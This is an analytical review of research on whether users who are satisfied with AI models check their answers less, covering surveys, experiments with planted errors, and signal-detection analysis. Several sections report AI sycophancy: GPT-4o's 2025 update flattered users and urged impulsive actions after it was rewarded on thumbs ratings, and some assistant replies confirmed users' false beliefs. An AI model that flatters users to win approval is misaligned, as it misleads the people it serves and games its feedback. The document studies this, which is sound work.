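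The sycophantic personas did not score higher than the baseline on satisfaction, trust or respect. One explanation is that the baseline was already agreeable enough. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than the sycophantic personas' feedback did. Based on these ratings, a company would have no reason to make its assistant more sycophantic, but it would lose approval if it made the assistant less willing to give in to users.

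This is limited evidence. The accuracy figures come from the test questions, not from the participants' conversations, and the four-day week has no correct answer for an assistant to defend. The objective persona was also told to be direct, keep things short and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain did not measure checking, and they asked participants not to use search engines or other AI tools, so the study does not show whether satisfaction changes how much people check an assistant's answers.

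Another study by the same researchers slightly weakens the case for the objective persona. They had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the personas. People who worked with the objective persona added an average of about 15 words to a draft, compared with about 9 for the baseline. The quality of the final emails, as graded by another language model, didn't differ detectably between personas. Users who prefer the gentler assistant may therefore write short emails that are just as good.

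Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they want from AI. The participants who rated the objective persona lower may also have wanted the truth but failed to recognise when they were getting more of it.

### Approval for conversations that may mislead

Experiments last twenty minutes or so and deal with matters that participants may not care about. The study by Sharma and colleagues covers what people bring to an assistant on their own. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the team used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them individually. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and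 actions that don't reflect their own values. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant may give the user a false picture of the world, for instance by confirming that strangers are plotting against them.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, for example by sending a lover messages that the assistant has scripted word for word.

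Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms also fell between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs came more often from the assistant enthusiastically agreeing with something the user already suspected than from outright invention, which was seldom the cause.

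To measure satisfaction, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They calculated the share of thumbs-up ratings for all conversations, for those with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| | Approval where the potential was present | Approval where there were signs of actual harm |
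|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Approval was high when there was only a risk. It stayed high when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of those the team describes kept believing them. Approval fell when people had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it. Some of them had sent messages to a partner or relative and later felt that the words weren't their own.

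Part of this split follows from how the team identified harm. They detected regretted actions by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The signs of a false belief include a user thanking the AI for revealing the truth. The low ratings also come only from people who returned to the same conversation after things went wrong. Someone who sent a message, lost a friend over it and never reopened the chat may have left a thumbs up the day before. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if satisfaction falls only when people notice a harm.

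The comparison has other weaknesses. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down in these data rates the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. High approval for handing over a decision may also be sensible. A shy person who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself.

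They also tested whether the training process described above would reward disempowering replies. They took 360 invented prompts chosen to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and kept the answer that a preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for a high score, so disempowering replies should have become more common as the number of answers grew if the preference model favoured them. Their frequency did not change much. The preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the bias in raw thumbs ratings. However, it did not remove the disempowering replies, and the automated grader was sometimes inconsistent.

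### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that shifted the balance between such signals. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT's users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the post-mortem, in which OpenAI explains that this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. The user ratings were probably not the only cause. The software developer Simon Willison quotes another passage, in which OpenAI says the update also changed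 how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early view was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, says that before the release, some testers warned that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI's formal evaluations had not caught the problem, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests liked it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' warnings and released the model.

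Within days other users were complaining that ChatGPT had become obsequious, so people did dislike the flattery once they had seen enough of it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs up when ChatGPT compliments one business plan, but by the tenth plan the user has probably worked out that it compliments them all.

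### What satisfied users get right

Satisfaction measures more than charm. The people who enjoyed the car-shopping tool finished in half the time and were just as accurate as the others on the first four tasks. Bing Chat's users did equally good work with fewer clicks. Approval fell sharply among people who regretted acting on Claude's words, and OpenAI still regarded a thumbs down as good evidence of a fault even while explaining how thumbs ratings had helped to spoil a model. Ratings reflect time saved and failures that users can see, but they are much less sensitive to errors that stay hidden.

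How well ratings track accuracy therefore depends on how many errors come to light before people rate. Suppose a plain assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a flattering one 10%. When users notice no error, 80% of them approve of the plain assistant and 82% of the flatterer. When they do notice one, only 20% approve of either. If *q* is the share of errors that users notice, the approval rates are

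plain: 80% − 3*q*%

flattering: 82% − 6.2*q*%

If users notice a quarter of the errors, the flattering assistant scores higher than the plain one, 80.5% to 79.3%, despite being wrong twice as often. If they notice every error, the plain assistant scores higher, 77.0% to 75.8%. The two score the same when users notice 62.5% of errors.

A company that relies on ratings might therefore do better to ask for them later. A programmer usually learns quickly whether code runs, so an immediate rating of a coding answer is fairly informative about its accuracy. Someone who asked how to word an apology may need a week to find out how it was received. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on longer-term outcomes for users instead of momentary satisfaction. That would help with the apology, but much less with an essay containing a wrong date that nobody checks.

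## Whether contented users check less

A user can be pleased with an assistant that is often wrong, because ratings reflect speed and agreeableness as well as accuracy. This would do little harm if pleased users still checked its answers. The concern about complacency therefore also assumes that they check less than other people do, which few researchers have tested directly. Most have measured trust or confidence instead of satisfaction, and most have asked people about their checking instead of observing it.

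### How often people check

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which helped fund the work. Two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, as did 76% of students who use AI in their studies. Excluding students who said they did so only rarely, the student figure is 49%. Of the students, 52% said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it.

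Other surveys give different numbers. F-Secure (2026), a security company, found that 29.9% of chatbot users regularly check the answers, 34.6% do so only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never do. Nine in ten respondents said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, so most of those who rarely or never check still see it as their job. The National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release, reports that only about 12% rarely or never verify answers and 17.4% always do. Much of the gap probably comes from wording, since the surveys offered different answer options and let respondents decide what counts as a check. A low rate of checking doesn't prove complacency, because under the break-even rule a person who mostly asks for recipes and film suggestions should rarely check.

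None of these figures separates satisfied users from the rest. The closest comparison is by frequency of use. According to the press release, 14% of daily users always verify, slightly below the figure for all users. People who use a product every day presumably like it, but they also ask it more questions, which makes it harder to verify every answer. The same survey found that 59% of people who trust AI more than Google still use Google to check it.

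Asking people whether they have ever skipped a check is a poor measure of how often they check. In the Melbourne survey, employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also to report engaging critically most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Someone who uses AI for hundreds of tasks can check many of the results and still leave many others unchecked.

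The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers also looked at what predicts critical engagement among employees whose organisations use AI. Trust in AI at work was associated with less critical engagement (a coefficient of −0.24) and performance benefits from AI with more (0.21), each with the other held constant. Knowledge of AI had the largest coefficient, at 0.41. A contented employee will often have both the trust and the benefits, so the two associations would roughly cancel out if the scales are comparable. However, all the answers come from a single questionnaire, and people who like to describe themselves as capable may have claimed both the benefits and the carefulness.

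### Confidence in the assistant

Asking people about particular tasks is more informative than asking about their general habits. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, recruited 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result. They reported critical thinking in 555 examples (59%).

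Lee and colleagues then used a regression to test which ratings were associated with critical thinking. The results below are converted from the paper's coefficients.

| One step up in | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task | −50% |
| Confidence in doing the task oneself | +30% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | +36% |
| General tendency to reflect on one's work | +68% |
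| General trust in AI | −1% (no detectable relation) |

A step is one point on the five-point scale for the three kinds of confidence, and one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's scores are around the average) for the other two. Halving the odds is a big difference. If a worker whose confidence in the AI is 3 has an even chance of thinking critically about a task, an otherwise similar worker has about a one-in-three chance at a confidence of 4 and a one-in-five chance at 5.

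General trust in AI had no such link. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task may already have captured whatever general trust would have explained. If so, the important factor is how well people think the AI can do a particular task, such as tidying up an email. Someone who likes AI in general may still think hard about tasks they doubt it can do.

Often that judgment is sensible. One participant had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do this easily, and never thought about it further. Another believed that AI's information was always truthful. Although the first was probably right not to check and the second was certainly wrong, both would count in the regression as confident people who didn't think critically.

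Participants gave many reasons besides contentment for not thinking critically. Of the 319 participants, 83 cited trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 cited the triviality of the task, and 44 cited lack of time. A sales representative explained that anyone who misses the daily quota risks losing the job, which leaves little time to think about what the AI has written. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, for example because they didn't know the subject.

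"Critical thinking" in this survey also covers more than checking. It includes comparing output with outside sources, which 114 participants did, and examining the sources the AI had cited, which 23 did, but some participants counted rewording a prompt or settling on a goal as critical thinking.

Satisfaction may also have distorted the answers. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically, often when they were satisfied with the AI's response. The researchers take this as a sign that satisfied users may evaluate less. But satisfied users might instead check about as much as others and find it so easy that they don't think to report it.

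Press coverage made the study sound more alarming than it was. The headline of the Fortune article *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025) describes the study as a warning that AI is leaving our judgment "atrophied and unprepared". In the paper, those words are part of a summary of Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. Lee and colleagues surveyed each person once, so they couldn't have found a decline in anyone's thinking, and they say their analysis doesn't establish causation.

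### Checking recorded by a browser

Yazan and colleagues recorded behavior rather than self-reports, using a browser extension to log the pages 199 people opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right three times and wrong three times for each person. One question asked which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot told some participants Colombia, which is correct, and others Venezuela. Participants could open a Google search with a button below the chat or use any other source.

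Eighty-two people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 never did, and the other 54 did for only some questions. Yet in written comments after the task, 115 people described checking only under certain conditions, more than twice the 54 in the log. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool, but the mismatch is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how they check.

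People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open an outside page. The coefficient is −2.72, which applies to people with the same underlying tendency to check. Under a standard approximation that averages over everyone, a person one standard deviation above the average in trust would open an outside page on a little over a third of the questions, and a person one standard deviation below it on about three-quarters.

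The more trusting participants were, however, more likely than others to send the chatbot a message, so some may have been checking its answer by asking it again. This is a weak check, since a chatbot that has confused two countries once may well do it again.

This experiment does not show that trust made people check less, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. Checking may instead have lowered trust. Someone who looked up all six answers might have found three of them wrong, which would be a good reason to give the chatbot a low score that someone who looked up nothing would not have. The average trust score was 3.43 on a seven-point scale, a little below the midpoint, which fits this explanation, although the participants may have distrusted chatbots all along. They were also an unusual group, since most people who started the survey quit when they learned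 they had to install the extension.

Yazan and colleagues did vary the chatbot's manner at random, giving some participants answers in a neutral style and others the same answers reworded with enthusiasm and emojis. This comes close to testing the second premise, since a friendly manner can please people without making an answer more accurate. The warm chatbot had no detectable effect on how often people opened outside pages, but it roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer.

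Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict, warmth nudges people towards the chatbot without their noticing. That may be right, but agreement with correct answers rose by almost as much as agreement with wrong ones, though that rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right.

The experiment doesn't prove that warmth leaves checking unchanged, either. Most people checked everything or nothing, so asking each person six questions provided little more information than asking one. With about 100 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of roughly 17 percentage points or more in how often people checked. They would probably have missed a drop from 55% to 45% caused by a warm tone. They also didn't ask how satisfied people were.

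Participants opened outside pages about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though they did so more often when they thought a question would be hard for the chatbot. People who opened more outside pages were no more accurate overall.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a much smaller study, recorded satisfaction as well as clicks. Twelve undergraduates asked nine assistants questions and judged the accuracy of the answers. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every assistant and were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when it came from Qwen, a Chinese assistant whose references had scored lowest for accuracy in the researchers'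 review.

Almost all the students were satisfied and hardly any clicked, so these results can't show whether satisfaction reduced checking. There was no dissatisfied group for comparison, and dissatisfied students might have clicked just as little. One of the questions was why leaves change colour in the fall, which some students presumably knew already. If the click rate is a share of references, then 12% of ChatGPT's average of 9.5 references is about one click per answer, a reasonable amount of checking for a question like that.

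### People who like their chatbot and check it anyway

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people about both satisfaction and checking, and found no sign that contented users check less. Two-thirds of the respondents used a chatbot every day. They rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Pyae measured satisfaction with two further questions, on whether the chatbot helped with tasks and whether people enjoyed using it. About 67% of respondents agreed that they double-checked, and 10.5% disagreed.

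The correlation between trust and double-checking was .01, which means almost no linear relation. Satisfaction correlated weakly with double-checking (.21), so more satisfied users reported checking slightly more, but this accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the answers and is less sensitive to extreme ones, was .10 and not statistically significant.

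Satisfaction had a much stronger link with asking the chatbot to rephrase or improve an answer (.48). It was also linked with feeling comfortable about correcting the chatbot (.38) and with wanting to approve its actions in advance (.39). But users can refine an answer without checking it, for example by repeatedly asking for a shorter and livelier version of a false paragraph. Like the trusting participants who sent Yazan and colleagues' chatbot more messages, contented users may interact more with an assistant without being any more sceptical of it.

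In the written answers, some people described both trusting the chatbot and checking it. One usually trusted it after giving it all the data it needed, but always checked its response. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which careful writers do however good they think their spelling is. If checking is a habit like this, there is no reason to expect it to vary with a person's opinion of the assistant.

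This survey provides only limited evidence. It measured each habit with one question, and people may say they double-check because it sounds responsible. Pyae recruited through online communities interested in technology, and most respondents were students or worked in computing or engineering. Because 78% scored 4 or more out of 5 for satisfaction, the survey mostly compares very satisfied people with fairly satisfied ones. It also leaves out people who were unhappy enough to give up on chatbots.

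The result for trust is also less stable than it looks. Five of the 153 participants had given the same response to all ten rating questions. When Pyae removed them, the correlation between trust and double-checking went from .01 to −.12, and the rank correlation was −.15, which just missed significance. Pyae counts the original finding as preserved, but that is a large shift for five people to cause. Uniform answers like theirs tend to raise every correlation, so they may also have inflated the .21 for satisfaction.

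Noise in the answers matters too, because it shrinks correlations towards zero. If 60% of the variation in the answers to each question reflected real differences between people, a measured correlation of −.12 would mean a true correlation of about −.20.

Pyae's published figures allow one further calculation. Trust and satisfaction had a correlation of .50 with each other, so part of what satisfied people have in common is trust. With satisfaction held constant, the correlation between trust and double-checking in the full sample becomes

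(.01 − .50 × .21) / √((1 − .50²) × (1 − .21²)) ≈ −.11.

The same formula gives about .24 for satisfaction and double-checking with trust held constant. The −.11 could easily be due to chance, but the signs match the Melbourne survey, where trust was associated with less critical engagement and performance benefits with more. Satisfaction may have two parts that affect checking differently. One is the belief that the answers are right, which gives people less reason to check. The other is pleasure in a useful tool, which may lead people to use the assistant for things that matter to them and so take more care.

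### Work that looks finished

People may also check less because of how an answer looks, whatever they feel about the assistant. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automated classifiers to analyze 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or code. In those conversations, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and to specify a format (by 14.5). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1).

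Anthropic offers three possible explanations:

- The work looks polished and functional, so users treat it as finished.
- Factual precision matters less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface.
- Users do their checking somewhere else, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

Only the first explanation would be complacency. The third is quite likely for code, since running a program is often a better test than asking its author to explain it. The classifiers had access only to the conversations, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test the second by comparing only tasks where facts are crucial, such as legal documents, and the third by recording what people do with an artifact after they leave the chat.

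In the same study, users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. This may reflect vigilance, or it may be because longer conversations give users more chances to question Claude. In conversations with artifacts, refinement was 9.7 percentage points more common, but questioning was less common. Anthropic didn't relate any of this to satisfaction, so the study supports the second premise only if polish pleases users and also makes them question less.

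### Which way the influence runs

Users seem to check results less when they are confident that an assistant can do a particular task. There is much less evidence that satisfied users check less, and the only survey covering both satisfaction and checking weakly suggests the opposite. Even if a large, careful survey showed that satisfied users check less, it couldn't rule out that they stayed satisfied because they checked less.

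Two imaginary users, Carla and Dan, each get 100 answers from the same assistant, and 10 of each user's answers are wrong. A check catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct answer. Carla checks every answer, and Dan checks one in ten, chosen at random.

| | Carla | Dan (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 100 | 10 |
| Errors seen | 8 | 0.8 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 9.2 |
| Errors seen as a share of answers checked | 8% | 8% |
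| Errors seen as a share of all answers | 8% | 0.8% |

Dan has about a 42% chance of seeing no errors. Suppose both users would initially give the assistant five stars and take off a tenth of a star for each error they see. Carla's final rating is 4.2 stars, and Dan's is 4.9 on average. A survey at that point would find that the happier user checks less and misses more errors. But satisfaction did not influence how much either user checked, because they began with the same opinion and differed only in their habits.

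Dan is happier than Carla only because he mistakenly counts the 90 answers he never checked as good. Both users found the same share of errors among the answers they checked, so if Dan treated his ten checks as a sample, he would on average think the assistant just as unreliable as Carla does. The mistake is easy to make because an error he doesn't notice seems the same to him as a correct answer.

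How much this matters depends on the error rate. If one answer in 100 is wrong, Carla sees 0.8 errors on average and Dan 0.08, and both would give the assistant at least 4.9 stars. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were wrong, so people who checked had far more chances to be disappointed than they would with a good assistant.

A third factor could also cause both satisfaction and less checking. Someone who uses an assistant only to fix spelling is satisfied and checks little because the assistant seldom fails at that task. Such differences between tasks could largely explain the halved odds in Lee and colleagues' survey. A person in a hurry may also be especially grateful for speed and have no time to check.

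Other influences work in the opposite direction. Carla has seen 92 answers pass her checks, which may reassure her. A student who checks the facts in an essay may get better marks and so like the assistant more. These influences can operate at once and partly cancel out, so the weak positive correlation that Pyae found between satisfaction and double-checking doesn't rule out the possibility that satisfaction sometimes makes people check less.

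### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers have already tried most parts of a suitable experiment. Naveed and Fain measured how an assistant's manner affected satisfaction, and Yazan and colleagues measured how it affected checking, but neither study measured both. A combined experiment could recruit people who already use an assistant at work and spend the first two weeks recording how satisfied they are, how much they trust it and how often they consult other sources. Measuring trust at this stage would avoid the problem of asking people about it after they have caught the assistant's errors.

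The researchers would then make two independent random assignments. The first would vary how pleasant the assistant is. Everyone would get answers with the same content and the same planted errors, but one group would get them quickly and in a friendly style, and the other slowly and in a plain style. If satisfaction makes people careless, the group with the more pleasant assistant should check less within days, before either group has had much chance to discover errors.

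The second assignment would vary how much participants check. For two weeks, the researchers would pay half of them to check every answer and the rest to check one in ten, which the software would choose at random. If checking makes people less satisfied by exposing errors, those who check everything should give lower ratings at the end. They might also give lower ratings because checking is tedious, so another group should check every answer from an assistant with no planted errors. To keep the two tests separate, the researchers would measure the effect of the assistant's manner only when participants could check as much or as little as they liked.

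A friendly style could affect checking for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Of the seven participants who mentioned warmth to Yazan and colleagues, four saw it as a fault in the chatbot, and gushing may make some people wary. A better experiment would raise satisfaction in several ways, such as greater speed, a clearer layout and a warmer tone, and test each on a separate group. If satisfaction is really the cause, checking should fall roughly in proportion to the rise in satisfaction, whichever method produced it.

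The experiment would need many people if it compared separate groups, because individuals differ so much in how often they check. With a spread like the one Yazan and colleagues found, it would take roughly 300 people per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 1,200 to detect one of 5. It would need far fewer if each person used the friendly version for some weeks and the plain version for others, because the researchers could then compare each person's checking under the two versions. They would have to vary the order, in case finding an error in the first version makes someone warier of the second.

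## How often people catch an assistant's errors

If satisfied users check less, the harm depends on how many errors their checks would have caught. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more outside pages were no more accurate overall. More checking therefore doesn't always mean fewer missed errors, contrary to the third premise of the concern about satisfied users.

To measure how often people catch an assistant's errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They give people an assistant that is right on some questions and wrong on others, and count how many of the wrong answers people reject. That count can mislead, because a person who rejects every answer will also reject all the wrong ones. Of the 18 studies tabulated in Blanchard and colleagues' review, only one has an outcome measure designed to separate good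 judgment from general suspicion.

### Good judgment and general suspicion

That measure comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. Applied to checking an assistant's answers, the theory assumes that each answer seems suspect to the user to some degree. Wrong answers seem more suspect on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The user rejects an answer when it seems suspect enough to pass some threshold.

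Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, and *F* the share of right answers that the same person rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, and it is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The criterion measures reluctance to reject. A high value means the person accepts most answers, and a negative one means they reject most.

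Three imaginary users show the difference.

| | Wrong answers rejected (*H*) | Right answers rejected (*F*) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Suspicious user | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Discerning user | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |

The suspicious user catches more than twice as many errors as the trusting one but is hardly any better at telling which answers are wrong. A lower threshold raised both *H* and *F*. If an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong, the suspicious user on average catches 6.5 errors and rejects 31.5 good answers.

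A pleasant assistant could make people miss errors by dulling their judgment or by making them slower to object. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot may have had the second effect.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the best-known experiments of this type. There were three, with 1,372 participants in all, and each was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

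In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and explain it briefly. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chat window got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

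These averages include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. If wrong advice had an effect only when people opened the chat, the 14.3-point fall works out to about 27 points on the questions where they did (14.3 / 0.528).

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. In their first experiment, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time, which is the source of the "80%" that people cite. The other cited figure, 73.2%, pools all three experiments and a small extra online sample. It is lower partly because the pool includes people whom the researchers paid for accuracy. Both figures count only questions on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened the chat and followed its wrong answer on about 42%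 of all the questions for which it was set to give one.

People who reject a wrong answer don't always give the right one. In the pooled data, people corrected the wrong answer 19.7% of the time and replaced it with a different wrong answer another 7.1% of the time.

"Surrender" is a strong word for what Shaw and Nave observed. The planted error was one that many people make unaided, so some of those who followed it would have given the same answer anyway. Others may have worked through the explanation and found it convincing. The final answer doesn't show how hard anyone thought, which was also true of the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. The comparison with people working alone is stronger evidence of harm than the 80% figure.

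### Money, feedback and a countdown

The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds for each question. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The table gives the rejection rates when people had opened the chat, and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from them.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
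|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

These values pool everyone's answers, so they may hide large differences between people. Even so, sensitivity was poor in most conditions, meaning that people rejected wrong answers only a little more often than right ones. They were also reluctant to reject any answer.

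Incentives with feedback doubled the share of errors that people caught. People also rejected slightly fewer right answers, so their sensitivity rose a good deal, which more suspicion alone could not have achieved. This is the strongest support for the third premise among these experiments, since people with more reason to check let fewer errors through. But Shaw and Nave didn't measure checking itself, and they always combined the money with the feedback. The feedback may have caused most of the improvement by showing people that the assistant was often wrong.

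The same people also became much better at the questions without AI. On a single question without the chat, 64.2% of them answered correctly, against 42.4% of those without incentives or feedback. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that motivation made wrong advice less harmful.

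The effect of the time limit is harder to interpret. The negative sensitivity in the table might suggest that hurried people were more likely to reject correct answers than wrong ones, but the difference from the untimed group was not statistically significant, and some answers may have been counted as rejected because people ran out of time. In the pooled analysis, people both rejected and corrected 6.2% of wrong answers under time pressure, which reduced the share by about 12 percentage points.

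### Who rejects wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were worse at catching its errors. In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. Each extra standard deviation on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, reduced those odds by about 77%. Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, had no reliable link with following wrong answers in that experiment, but when Shaw and Nave pooled all three, it predicted that people would correct an error instead of accepting it.

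Shaw and Nave did not measure satisfaction, so their closest evidence about satisfied users is the result for trust. In the second experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed its answers more often, counting right and wrong answers together, which is what a higher criterion would produce. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after answering the questions, so, as in Yazan and colleagues' study, catching errors may have lowered their trust, rather than lower trust leading them to catch more errors.

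### Doctors and trip planners

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

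Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than these averages. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on the three cases without errors, the 14-point gap means a loss of about 28 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did could be around 40 points.

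But the trial had no group without AI. Some of the loss comes from not having good advice, and doctors given flawed recommendations may or may not have done worse than they would have with none. Since every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't make them immune to flawed recommendations.

To study in more detail how people miss errors, Liu and colleagues recorded what 77 participants did on screen during three tasks with a chatbot whose replies contained planted misinformation. Participants needed common sense to check the replies when ranking items by their usefulness for survival, the original text when summarising an article, and an online search when planning a trip. The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses, and measured overreliance by how much of the misinformation ended up in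 people's final work.

People with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully at the start. After verifying the chatbot's reply, they worked more independently, moved to specific places in the text and edited what they had pasted. Those with high overreliance tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections, return repeatedly to the chatbot's reply, and navigate the page less precisely, moving towards its most prominent parts. Some hesitated over a piece of misinformation and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it anyway.

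Some of these links are almost built into the measure, because anyone who pastes a whole reply also pastes its errors. The link with reading the task first is more interesting, since reading the task doesn't itself remove any errors. However, careful readers may differ from others in many ways, so the study doesn't show that making people read more would help. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits intended to make them need it, which probably increased reliance. The measure counts only misinformation that people kept, so a user who distrusted every sentence would score as well as a discerning one.

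### Assistants that are always wrong

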